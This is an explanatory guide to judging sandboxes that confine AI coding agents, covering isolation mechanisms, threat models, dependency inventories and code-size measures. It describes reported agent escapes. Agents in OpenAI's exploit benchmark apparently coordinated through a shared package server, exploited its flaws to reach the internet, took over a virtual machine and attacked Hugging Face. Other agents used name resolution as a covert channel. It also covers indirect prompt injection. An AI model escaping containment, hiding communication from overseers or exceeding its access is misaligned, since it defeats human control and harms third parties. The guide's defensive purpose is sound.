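# How to judge whether software that confines AI agents can be trusted

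## What containment software does and what trusting it involves

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools with little human supervision. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files, installs libraries and runs tests through the same command line a programmer would use. Containment software, which programmers usually call a sandbox, limits what an agent can read, change or contact. The host is the machine that the sandbox runs on and has to protect.

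A team might want a coding agent to work through a list of bugs overnight. If the agent has to ask permission before each command, it will be stuck waiting while everyone is asleep. The team could instead set limits in advance and let the agent work freely inside them. *Sandboxing*, Anthropic's guide to the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, recommends this approach for much the same reason. The team must then choose the software that enforces those limits. The options range from a small Linux utility to a virtual machine rented by the hour, and they work in quite different ways, so a team can't tell what it is relying on unless it knows how its sandbox works.

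### What happens to one command

Suppose the agent installs a third-party library. The installer downloads an archive, unpacks it and runs a set-up script that strangers wrote. Suppose the script then tries to open the private key the programmer uses to log in to other machines. A program can open a file only by sending a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls hardware, files, memory and processes. The kind of boundary determines what happens to that request.

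The lightest boundaries add rules to the kernel that already runs the host. The set-up script then runs as an ordinary process on the machine, under restrictions. On Linux, the utility bubblewrap restricts which files the process can find. According to its manual page, *bwrap*, the process starts with an empty filesystem, to which the caller adds chosen directories. If the key is in none of them, the kernel reports that no such file exists. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, leaves the file where it is and refuses access. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules that permit particular actions on parts of the file tree and on TCP ports, the numbered channels for most internet connections. A process applies the rules to itself, its child processes inherit them, and none of them can remove the rules. The file rules don't cover files that the process opened before applying them, and permission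 to connect on the port for secure web traffic applies to every server that uses it.

Seccomp, also part of Linux, filters the system calls themselves. Before each call, the kernel runs a small filter program on the call's number and arguments. The result determines whether the kernel allows the call, fails it with an error, kills the process, or refers the call to another program. The filter cannot follow pointers, and a file's name is passed as a pointer to memory, so seccomp can forbid opening files altogether but cannot block only the private key. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers to expose less of the kernel.

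Seatbelt, the sandboxing mechanism built into macOS, checks what a process does against a profile of permitted actions. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic adds a proxy server outside the sandbox that allows network traffic only to approved domains.

A container uses much the same kernel features in a more finished package. Docker relies on a program called runc for the low-level work. It gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network, limits their use of memory and processor time, and starts the command. After that, the command's system calls go straight to the host's kernel without passing through runc. When the script requests the key, the kernel looks for it among the container's files and does not find it.

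Google's gVisor is a userspace kernel, an ordinary program that answers the confined code's system calls itself. It intercepts the request, and a component called the Sentry, written in the programming language Go, looks for the key in the filesystem that it presents to the script. When the script needs something real, such as a file from the project, the Sentry or a companion process makes its own request to the host. To reach the host's kernel, an attacker would normally need one flaw in the Sentry and then another that the Sentry's limited set of calls can trigger. *Agent Sandboxing*, an undated overview of the field, puts gVisor's slowdown at 10 to 30 per cent for programs that make many system calls, and some programs fail because gVisor does not implement every call.

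A microVM goes further and gives the command a complete kernel inside a small virtual machine. This guest kernel handles the script's system call by searching a virtual disk. The host becomes involved only when the guest kernel needs hardware, for example to write a block to disk or send a packet. The guest kernel then addresses a virtual device, and a virtual machine monitor (such as Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or libkrun) emulates that device and makes the corresponding request to the host. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from everything else. Firecracker itself also runs under a seccomp filter and container-style restrictions, in case confined code takes control of it.

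*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five products, divides containment into four layers, from top to bottom: the confined program, the kernel that handles its system calls, the runtime that mediates, and the host's kernel. The second layer is a separate kernel in a microVM, an imitation of a kernel in gVisor, and the host's own kernel in a container. When the researchers queried a runc container for its kernel version, it returned exactly the host's. Any flaw in the host's kernel that an ordinary program can trigger is therefore also present inside the container, at the same patch level.

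A hosted service sends the agent's commands over the network to a provider, who runs them behind one of the boundaries above. The provider's machine doesn't hold the programmer's key unless the team uploads it, but it does hold the project's source code and any passwords the agent needs for its work. The provider must now protect its host from every customer's agents. The team also can no longer inspect the engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could determine which version of Firecracker a self-hosted copy of the product E2B uses, but not which version E2B's own cloud uses, which they recorded as "opaque".

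None of these boundaries prevents misuse of access that the team has allowed. If the script can read the project and contact any server, it can send the project to an outside server without crossing a boundary. Anthropic therefore argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could leak any keys it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the host's files to gain network access.

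### Engine, product and configuration

The engine, such as runc, gVisor or Firecracker, isolates the agent. The product is the package the team installs or rents, which is built around an engine. The configuration is the group of settings the team chooses or leaves at their defaults. Any one of these can fail while the other two work correctly, so a good reputation for one is little evidence that the others can be trusted.

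An engine fails because of errors in its own code. For example, if the code that emulates a network card writes past the end of a block of memory, the guest may gain control of the virtual machine monitor, even if the product's makers packaged the monitor carefully.

A product with a sound engine can still fail if it runs some things outside that engine. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands that the agent runs. Anthropic lists the built-in tools, the MCP servers (separate programs that supply a model with extra tools) and the hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) as outside the sandbox. To confine these too, the user has to run the whole of Claude Code inside a container or a similar wrapper. A product can also ship an old engine that lacks security fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that some products adopted an engine's fixes at once and others more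 than a year late.

Configuration is the part that the team controls, and the easiest to get wrong. Bubblewrap's maintainers describe it as a tool for constructing sandboxes and "not a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security policy". If a caller gives the sandbox access to the programmer's home directory, any keys stored there are exposed, even though bubblewrap is working as designed. With Landlock, protection also depends on the kernel version. Salaün advises developers to apply whatever protections the running kernel supports, since they cannot know which version their users have. Landlock's network rules came later than its file rules, so on an older kernel the same program runs with its file access restricted and its network access open. The advice is sensible for most software, but a team that depends on the boundary may get different protection on two machines with identical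 settings.

A simple test catches the most basic of these errors. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to have a sandboxed command create a file in the home directory. If the file appears even though the settings do not permit writing there, the sandbox may be off or a package it needs may be missing. A sandbox that passes this test may still lack an optional part. On Linux, the seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine, must be installed separately.

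Product descriptions often don't distinguish the three. *Agent Sandboxing* describes Daytona, a product for running agents' code, as giving each sandbox its own kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov followed Daytona's documented default installation and got runc, with sandboxes sharing the host's kernel. Both accounts may be accurate, the first for the hosted service and the second for the version that a team installs itself. A team still has to check whether each of its sandboxes gets its own kernel.

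### Trusted parts and trustworthy parts

In computer security, "trusted" is closer to a warning than to the praise it implies in ordinary speech. Ross Anderson's standard textbook, *Security Engineering*, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who is seen selling secret key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

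A component is trusted if the system's security depends on it, which an engineer can determine by tracing the system's dependencies. A team that calls its sandbox trusted is therefore saying only that a failure would cause serious problems, not that the sandbox is likely to hold. Calling it trustworthy is a prediction. Nobody can observe in advance that software won't fail, so in practice "trustworthy" means that there is evidence the software will hold, and that evidence can be strong or weak.

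The trusted parts together make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. The definition dates from the 1980s, when the US Defense Department began to grade computer systems for security. It covers all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. Under this definition, enforcement also depends on the settings that administrators enter, so configuration matters too. Anything outside the TCB can be faulty or hostile without breaking the boundary. A sandbox is meant to keep the agent, and every library it downloads, outside the TCB.

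Confined code can send input to only some parts of the TCB. Those parts are the attack surface, and the kinds of boundary differ more in their attack surface than in any other respect.

| Boundary | What the confined command can send input to |
|---|---|
| Operating-system policy | The host's kernel, except for system calls that a filter refuses; any network proxy |
| Container (runc) | The host's kernel, on the same terms; runc itself while it starts or enters the container |
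| Userspace kernel (gVisor) | The Sentry and its companion process; the host's kernel only through the calls that these make |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, libkrun) | The virtual devices and KVM; the rest of the host's kernel only through the monitor's calls |
| Hosted service | The provider's engine, whichever it is, and the provider's software for managing sandboxes |

A smaller attack surface does not make the TCB smaller. A seccomp filter that refuses half of all system calls puts a lot of kernel code out of the script's reach, but the kernel still runs with full control of the machine, and the team still trusts all of it.

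### The reference monitor

The classic account of what a trusted mechanism should look like is James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which predates the term TCB and reports the conclusions of an expert panel. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to get at files they had no right to see. Computer security until then had mostly meant keeping outsiders out, but the panel had to consider a malicious user who was already inside and had permission to run any program he liked, as a coding agent does.

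The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions in the cells. The checking mechanism has to meet three requirements.

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
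2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying it.

Anderson applied these requirements to a computer of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. However, a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the system broke the second requirement. If GCOS III as a whole were counted as the checking mechanism, it would break the third requirement, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. On tampering, Anderson noted only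 that several attempts to break in had succeeded.

The same objection applies to Linux containers. The kernel that enforces a container's limits also contains file systems, network protocols and device drivers, nearly all running with full privileges. A flaw in any part that the container can reach may undo the limits. gVisor and the microVMs put a smaller layer between the contained program and the host's kernel, but they still run on that kernel.

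Most of the criteria for judging a sandbox derive from these requirements. Size and simplicity restate the third. Auditability also serves it, since an analyst needs the source code and some assurance that the installed program was built from it. Tampering with the mechanism before delivery defeats the first requirement as thoroughly as tampering afterwards, so the 1972 panel wanted the tools that turn source code into a running program to be either certified as free of hidden entrances or checked independently through their output.

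Tests provide evidence on all three requirements, but they are better at revealing flaws than at showing there are none. The Air Force already had "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into its systems. Anderson pointed out that a successful break-in proves there is a flaw, while a failed attempt leaves the system's security "unknown", and that much depends on the team's skill. Today's escape tests on sandboxes have the same limitation.

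None of the three requirements accounts for how mature the software is. They describe a finished mechanism, but the maintainers of a modern sandbox keep changing it, and each change could open a way around the check. A project's record of finding and repairing such mistakes is indirect evidence, but a team can actually obtain it. Anderson argued in the 1972 study that security added to an existing system had little chance of success. In a choice between established and new software, this favours engines written for isolation from the start, which also tend to be smaller. But years of use and attack produce evidence that a small new program cannot have.

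### CVEs and severity scores

Much of that record consists of CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which are public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities. Each is made up of a year and a serial number, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Many CVEs also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under a scheme called CVSS. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and how much it harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical.

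These scores don't always reflect the risk in a sandbox. A kernel flaw scores lower if only a program already on the machine can trigger it than if it works across the internet, because the attacker first has to get a program onto the machine. An agent in a container is already running there, so the score understates the risk to the team. A score can also overstate the risk. A critical flaw in a device driver is little threat from inside a microVM that gives the agent no way to reach that driver.

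CVE counts are even harder to interpret, because they rise with the number of people looking for vulnerabilities. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared engines, they found no published CVEs for libkrun, but they left it out of the ranking because they also found no ongoing automated testing by its developers and no academic study of it.

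## Listing everything the boundary depends on

A record of CVEs helps only with components that a team knows it relies on. Most teams could name the engine and the kernel, but fewer would name the package server or the editor in which a programmer later opens the agent's work. A weakness in either of these can break the boundary. A team can find such components by systematically listing everything the boundary depends on. How much the list must cover depends on what the agent might do.

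### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the agent might do and what the team has to protect from it. The mildest case is a careless agent, which deletes the wrong folder or overloads a server while trying to do its job. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published with its own sandboxing software, focuses mainly on accidents like these. A careless agent doesn't look for gaps, so even a simple boundary stops most accidents.

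An agent can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA's red team (specialists who test systems by attacking them), treats planted instructions as the main threat to coding agents. These instructions may be in a project's history, a proposed change to its code or a reply from an outside tool. The attacker chooses the goal, and NVIDIA names login keys and source code as major targets.

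Some agents look for a way out of their sandbox without being told to. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a model in training that, on 8 May 2026, had to complete a spreadsheet in a sandbox with no internet access. The spreadsheet referred to files on Google Drive. Unable to reach them, the model tried to make an internal package server fetch outside material for it, but failed. The task had nothing to do with security. An agent may test the boundary just because it can't reach a file it needs, so a team can't assume that an agent doing routine work will leave the boundary alone.

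Models in training run without some of the safeguards in released products. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack the infrastructure around them. It found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, on one kind of task, and a team that runs agents every night should still plan for rare attacks.

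The threat model also has to list what is at stake. For the team that leaves a coding agent to fix bugs overnight, the obvious entries are login keys, source code and the host. The list should also include the work of any other agents on the same servers, and other people's systems, which an agent with internet access can attack from the team's machines. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with the agents' abilities. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused outright a year earlier. The team therefore has to revise its list whenever the agent gets new access.

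### Separate requirements for tools, host and network

A label such as "strongly isolated" does not tell a team which of these dangers a sandbox addresses. AISI's guidance on choosing a sandbox classifies isolation on three separate axes:

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the machine underneath or compromising it.
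- Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

An agent that only summarises documents may not need to execute code, so host isolation may matter much less. The overnight coding agent has to run whatever the project contains, so restricting its tools achieves little and the team must rely on host and network isolation. AISI's software offers containers for getting started, clusters of containers for more complicated set-ups, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Moving from a container to a virtual machine improves host isolation but does not change network isolation.

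AISI keeps the model and its testing framework, Inspect, outside the sandbox. Inspect sends commands into the sandbox and runs only what it has explicitly started there. This gives the agent less to tamper with, but the boundary also depends on Inspect, because Inspect reads whatever the sandbox sends back. AISI is already considering whether a sandboxed agent could use its replies to attack Inspect's code.

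### Working outward from the agent

To make the inventory, the team starts at the agent's process and moves outward. For each component that receives anything from the agent, it writes down what the agent would gain by controlling that component and what the component can reach. The team adds everything within reach to the list and examines it the same way. It can stop at a component if controlling it would give the agent nothing that the threat model protects. The team should work from the running system, because a design diagram won't show a folder that someone shared without documenting it.

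Suppose the team runs its coding agent in a microVM on its own Linux server. The agent is allowed to install packages from an internal package server and send finished work to a code-hosting site. A programmer opens the project in an editor the next morning. A product page might summarize this in one line: each agent runs in its own microVM, with network access limited to an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations).

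The list starts with the guest kernel. Designers of microVMs assume that the guest may turn hostile, so an agent that controls the guest kernel has not yet escaped, but it has removed any limits that the kernel was enforcing, such as a firewall inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine monitor comes next, and the team should list each of its virtual devices. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled at attacking software. Trail of Bits based this warning on the repeated success of the model GPT 5.6-Cyber. Even a virtual display, which an overnight coding agent does not need, added a weakness that the model could exploit.

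The inventory should include the host's kernel, which runs beneath the monitor, along with the kernel's version and the date it was last patched. It should also include the launcher, the program that starts the microVM, attaches folders to it and collects its output. The launcher often runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. If it also reads settings from the project folder, the agent can change those settings before its next launch.

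The network proxy has the internet connection that the agent lacks, so an agent that exploits a flaw in it could gain access to the internet. Name resolution, which turns a website's name into a numerical address, is easier to overlook. The machine that looks up these addresses, called a resolver, may pass unfamiliar names on to servers elsewhere on the internet, so an agent can send out a message by hiding it in the name it looks up. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent used name resolution to reach a remote chatbot. NVIDIA advises teams to permit only designated, trusted resolvers.

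Every service on the allowlist needs its own entry in the list of dependencies. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that people usually judge such a service by the data that could leave through it. They should also consider what the service can contact, because an agent that takes it over gains the same connections. A service can also leak data without being taken over. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reported in October that a flaw in the network filtering of Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation, could let an approved server, while checking a digital certificate, carry data to an unapproved one.

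The agent in this example also holds a credential for the code-hosting site. The inventory should record what the credential permits and who else uses it. The industry group CoSAI distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do with it. In its example, an agent at a gym had permissions that limited it to the booking service but didn't limit whose bookings it could change. One precaution is to keep the real credential out of the sandbox. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has tried many sandboxes, describes a product called Deno Sandbox that gives the agent a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key on requests to approved servers. The agent can still use the key but can't steal it. The proxy deserves closer inspection because it holds every secret.

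The next items on the list are the programs on the host that read what the agent wrote. In July 2026 Pillar Security published a series of sandbox escapes. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains that in these escapes the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. In the example, the editor, the version-control program and the test tools could each be such a program.

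The last entry is the people who configure and watch the sandbox. According to Willison, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude attacked real systems. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left internet access open, although Claude had been told it had none.

The table compares the inventory with the one-line product description.

| Dependency | In the description? | What the team still has to find out |
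|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | Yes | Which limits would disappear if the agent controlled it |
| Virtual machine monitor | Yes | Its version, and which virtual devices it offers |
| Host kernel | No | Its version, and who installs security fixes |
| Launcher | No | Which account it uses, and whether it reads settings that the agent can edit |
| Network proxy | Partly | Whether traffic can go around it, and what it can contact |
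| Name resolution | No | Which machine answers, and whether it passes unknown names to the internet |
| Package server | Only as "an allowlist" | Who else uses it, whether agents can write to it, and what it can contact |
| Code-hosting site | Only as "an allowlist" | Which programs start automatically when new work arrives |
| Credentials | No | What each one permits, who shares it, and how fast the team can cancel it |
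| Editor and other host programs | No | Which files in the project they will run or obey |
| People | No | Who can change the settings, and who can stop a run at night |

The one-line description is accurate and covers the parts the vendor controls. The team is responsible for most of the remaining entries, so even an honest and thorough vendor could not fill in the whole table.

### NVIDIA's required controls

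NVIDIA's red team has drawn up a list of controls from its experience with planted instructions. It regards three as mandatory:

1. Block network connections except to known-good destinations.
2. Block writing to files outside the project folder.
3. Block writing to configuration files anywhere, including inside the project folder.

The rule on configuration files addresses much the same weakness that the Pillar escapes exploited. These files can define hooks, which often run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned settings file in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA therefore recommends that people edit these files by hand, and that the tool not offer a button to approve the agent's changes. It also recommends that the operating system enforce the rules, because a coding tool can inspect a command before starting it but can't control the other programs that the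 command starts.

NVIDIA recommends several other measures without calling them mandatory. The team should prevent the agent from reading files outside the project, confine the whole editor and its extensions, and give the sandbox a kernel separate from the host's. It should also keep secrets away from the agent and clear out old sandboxes before code and keys accumulate in them. A person should approve each exception individually, because NVIDIA considers it inadequate to grant permission once and reuse it.

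This ranking suits an agent that an attacker has misled and that has no special skill at breaking software. NVIDIA claims that network restrictions prevent theft "without additional exploits", and treats a separate kernel as optional. Against an agent that can find its own exploits, a separate kernel becomes much more important, and the network restriction is only as secure as the software behind each permitted destination.

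### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a container. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said its network access was limited to installing packages through an internal proxy.

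The proxy was Artifactory, an established product from the company JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could contact the internet because it had to download packages. OpenAI's technical report, published five weeks later, added that many research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, and that agents could write to it as well as read from it. An inventory would have recorded these details. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review that OpenAI invited, JFrog had not explicitly designed Artifactory to keep its users' activity apart. Containers that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other therefore had a shared place to leave messages.

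Agents began leaving notes there in May, during training. By 26 May they had found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them, and had used it to reach the internet. On 26 June they found an error in how Artifactory renewed access tokens and gained administrator rights. OpenAI had several chances to intervene.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
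|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator access | Staff rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential and resumed tests on 7 July |
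| 19 July | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

The July repair worked for about two days. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and that afternoon they started a new message board by creating folders whose names were messages. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this, because the server accepted the requests without a login. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 workers in its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

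Host isolation also failed. On 9 July, a day after agents regained internet access, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead. On 19 July, agents took over a machine that ran Artifactory by exploiting a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. Green notes that a warning about the flaw had been out for weeks. A stronger engine around the containers would have made the 9 July takeover harder, but it would not have closed the route through Artifactory.

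The alert of 19 July, which concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems, came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. These monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI estimates that its current ones would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

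Most of what is public about the failed components comes from OpenAI. METR's reviewers spent six days at the company, mostly studying the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure or check the claims in the company's technical report. JFrog's records offer some corroboration. Its notes for a repaired version of Artifactory credit eight CVEs to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

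OpenAI has since required virtual machines for high-risk code and put two independent layers of network control around them. It removed Artifactory from that research environment. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another service, except for a cached service that some tasks need.

### Whether a better sandbox would have been enough

The chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He objects that the only barrier between the agents and the internet was a proxy, which is weaker than a boundary that the operating system or hardware enforces. His company stands to gain if customers agree, but others without that interest hold a similar view. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek,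 who believes a freely available model from 2025, with suitable tools around it, could have made the same kind of escape. Ptacek thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

The record supports much of this. A shared credential, an unpatched kernel and a disregarded alert are ordinary failings, and security staff knew how to prevent them long before AI agents existed. The record gives weaker support in the case of the package server. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws in Artifactory that were unknown at the time. Careful settings would not have removed those flaws but could have made them less useful to the agents, for example by supplying a fixed set of packages from a server with no internet connection. Some tasks would then have lacked a package they needed, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its stricter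 controls slow its research.

Coder's chief executive also tried to score OpenAI's sandbox with a published taxonomy, but the public disclosures he used mostly lacked enough detail. This limits his argument, since he can't know how many of the missing details were already in order. The Harvard computer scientist James Mickens raises the same problem in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). He understands why a company might keep its sandbox design secret, but thinks that letting more people see it would uncover more faults.

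Other commentators doubt that containment alone is enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls. OpenAI attributes the attack partly to habits that its models picked up in training, such as cheating on tasks and persisting with impossible ones. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A model that stops and reports a broken task is less likely to test the limits of its sandbox.

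Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a post on whether sandboxing is sufficient, in which he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in the shared package cache that changed what other agents did. Green argues that if email or shared documents took the place of the cache, the same behavior could produce a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one agent to the next.

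Coder's chief executive is discussing unintended access, while Green's worm would spread through access that people grant on purpose. A thorough inventory and a stronger boundary help with unintended access, but they do much less to contain an agent that must read strangers' email and send replies, because its ordinary work already provides the channel. The overnight coding agent is easier to contain. It needs a known set of packages and one code repository, so its team can remove most of the channels and have a person review the work before any other program or agent acts on it.

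## Measuring the size and simplicity of the trusted code

An inventory lists the host's kernel and the launcher as one entry each, although the kernel may contain thousands of times as much code. The team's next job is to measure how much code each entry covers and how complicated that code is.

### Economy of mechanism

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing security mechanisms. The first, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder's explanation, which Levchenko reprinted for a university course in *Principles* (2017), is that people notice ordinary errors because the errors interrupt their work. An error that lets a program read a forbidden file goes unnoticed, because people doing normal work don't try to read forbidden files. Someone has to find it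 by going through the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short and easy to follow.

A textbook chapter, InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, says that a simple design has less in it to go wrong. A simple design also has fewer connections between components, so there are fewer places where one component must check the data another sends.

This reasoning assumes that somebody reads the code. It also assumes that the count covers all the code that could break the boundary. If developers move a feature from the engine into a helper that runs with the same privileges, the engine shrinks but the amount of trusted code stays the same. A cruder but common argument is that every thousand lines contain a certain number of errors, so less code means fewer errors. That holds only if the shorter program is as well written, line for line, as the longer one.

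### What to count

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, but they capture only part of what "small and simple" means for a sandbox.

| Measure | How a team can obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Run a counting tool on the source of the installed version | How much of the code the agent can reach |
| Interfaces open to the agent | List the permitted system calls, virtual devices and network services | How much code lies behind each one |
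| Privileges | Look up the account and powers of each running process | How easily an attacker could take the process over |
| Configuration options | List the optional features in the installed build and their settings | Settings that the product fixes in its own code |
| Third-party dependencies | Read the project's list of libraries and build tools | Which parts of each library the program uses |

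The last row covers more code than it appears to, because it includes the compiler, which could introduce errors when it turns source code into a running program. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the widely used compiler GCC at hundreds of thousands of lines, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 for the seL4 kernel. Anyone who trusts GCC to build the kernel is therefore trusting far more code in the compiler than in the kernel itself. The seL4 project avoids having to trust the compiler by checking its output separately.

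Simplicity is harder to measure than size. One common measure, cyclomatic complexity, rises with the number of branches in a program, the points where it can take more than one path. Some counting tools report it alongside the number of lines. In the Linux kernel, header files (which mostly hold definitions for other files to use) account for about 26 per cent of the code but only 2.5 per cent of the complexity. These figures come from a count of a test version of Linux 7.2 that the Linux writer sk made on 30 June 2026 and reported in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*.

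### Current line counts

sk's count also shows how much depends on the tool. One that counted every line of every file gave 43.2 million. The program cloc gave 30.5 million after leaving out comments and blank lines, while tokei and scc, which do the same, both gave about 32.4 million. Most of the difference comes from a type of file that describes hardware, which cloc doesn't recognise by default.

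Published totals are sometimes attributed to the wrong tool. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* attributes its figure to cloc, but in sk's test cloc gave only 40.4 million lines, even with comments and blanks. cloc also misidentified 36 files as Clojure, a programming language the kernel doesn't use. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, daroc (2026), an editor of the Linux news site LWN, traced the same mistake in an earlier count to some configuration files for tests.

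| Software | Lines of code | Date | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.2-rc1 | 32.4 million | June 2026 | tokei and scc, without comments or blank lines |
| runc | 310,000 | May 2026 | Lines of Go, from Andronchik and Lokhmakov |
| Firecracker | 85,000 | May 2026 | Lines of Rust, from the same study |
| libkrun | 72,000 | May 2026 | Lines of Rust, from the same study |
| seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 | March 2026 | Source lines, from Heiser |

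Andronchik and Lokhmakov give their three figures without naming the tool used, so the gap between runc and Firecracker should be treated with some caution. runc looks surprisingly large for a program that starts a container and mostly does little afterwards. Go projects often keep copies of third-party libraries in their source folder, while Rust projects usually download them at build time. If the count included runc's libraries but not Firecracker's, part of the gap comes from where the libraries are stored.

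A team considering gVisor or QEMU (an older virtual machine monitor that can emulate many more devices) should count the lines of code itself. It can run tokei or scc on the exact release it plans to install, leaving out tests and documentation and counting the libraries separately. It should record the version and the tool, because the count will soon be out of date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025), the Linux source doubled in the decade to early 2025.

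Most of the Linux kernel is device drivers. *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases* (2022) put their share at about 72 per cent of an older count of 22.7 million lines. The largest driver today, for AMD graphics processors, has about 6.35 million lines according to sk, and a server without an AMD graphics card doesn't need to load it. The total line count is therefore a much better indication of the range of hardware Linux supports than of how much code an agent could attack on one machine.

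### What a microkernel would have prevented

Linux is called a monolithic kernel because its drivers, file systems and network protocols all run with full privileges. A microkernel runs only the most basic functions with full privileges, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between programs. It runs everything else as ordinary programs with limited privileges.

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) tried to measure how much this design would help. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that had a critical severity score by late 2017. They imagined an operating system that ran on seL4 and could do everything Linux does, and judged how each flaw would affect a program on it that needed the network, stored files and a screen. They assumed that the program had no errors and encrypted its data where it could. Two of the researchers judged each vulnerability separately,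 and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little public detail to judge, which left 112.
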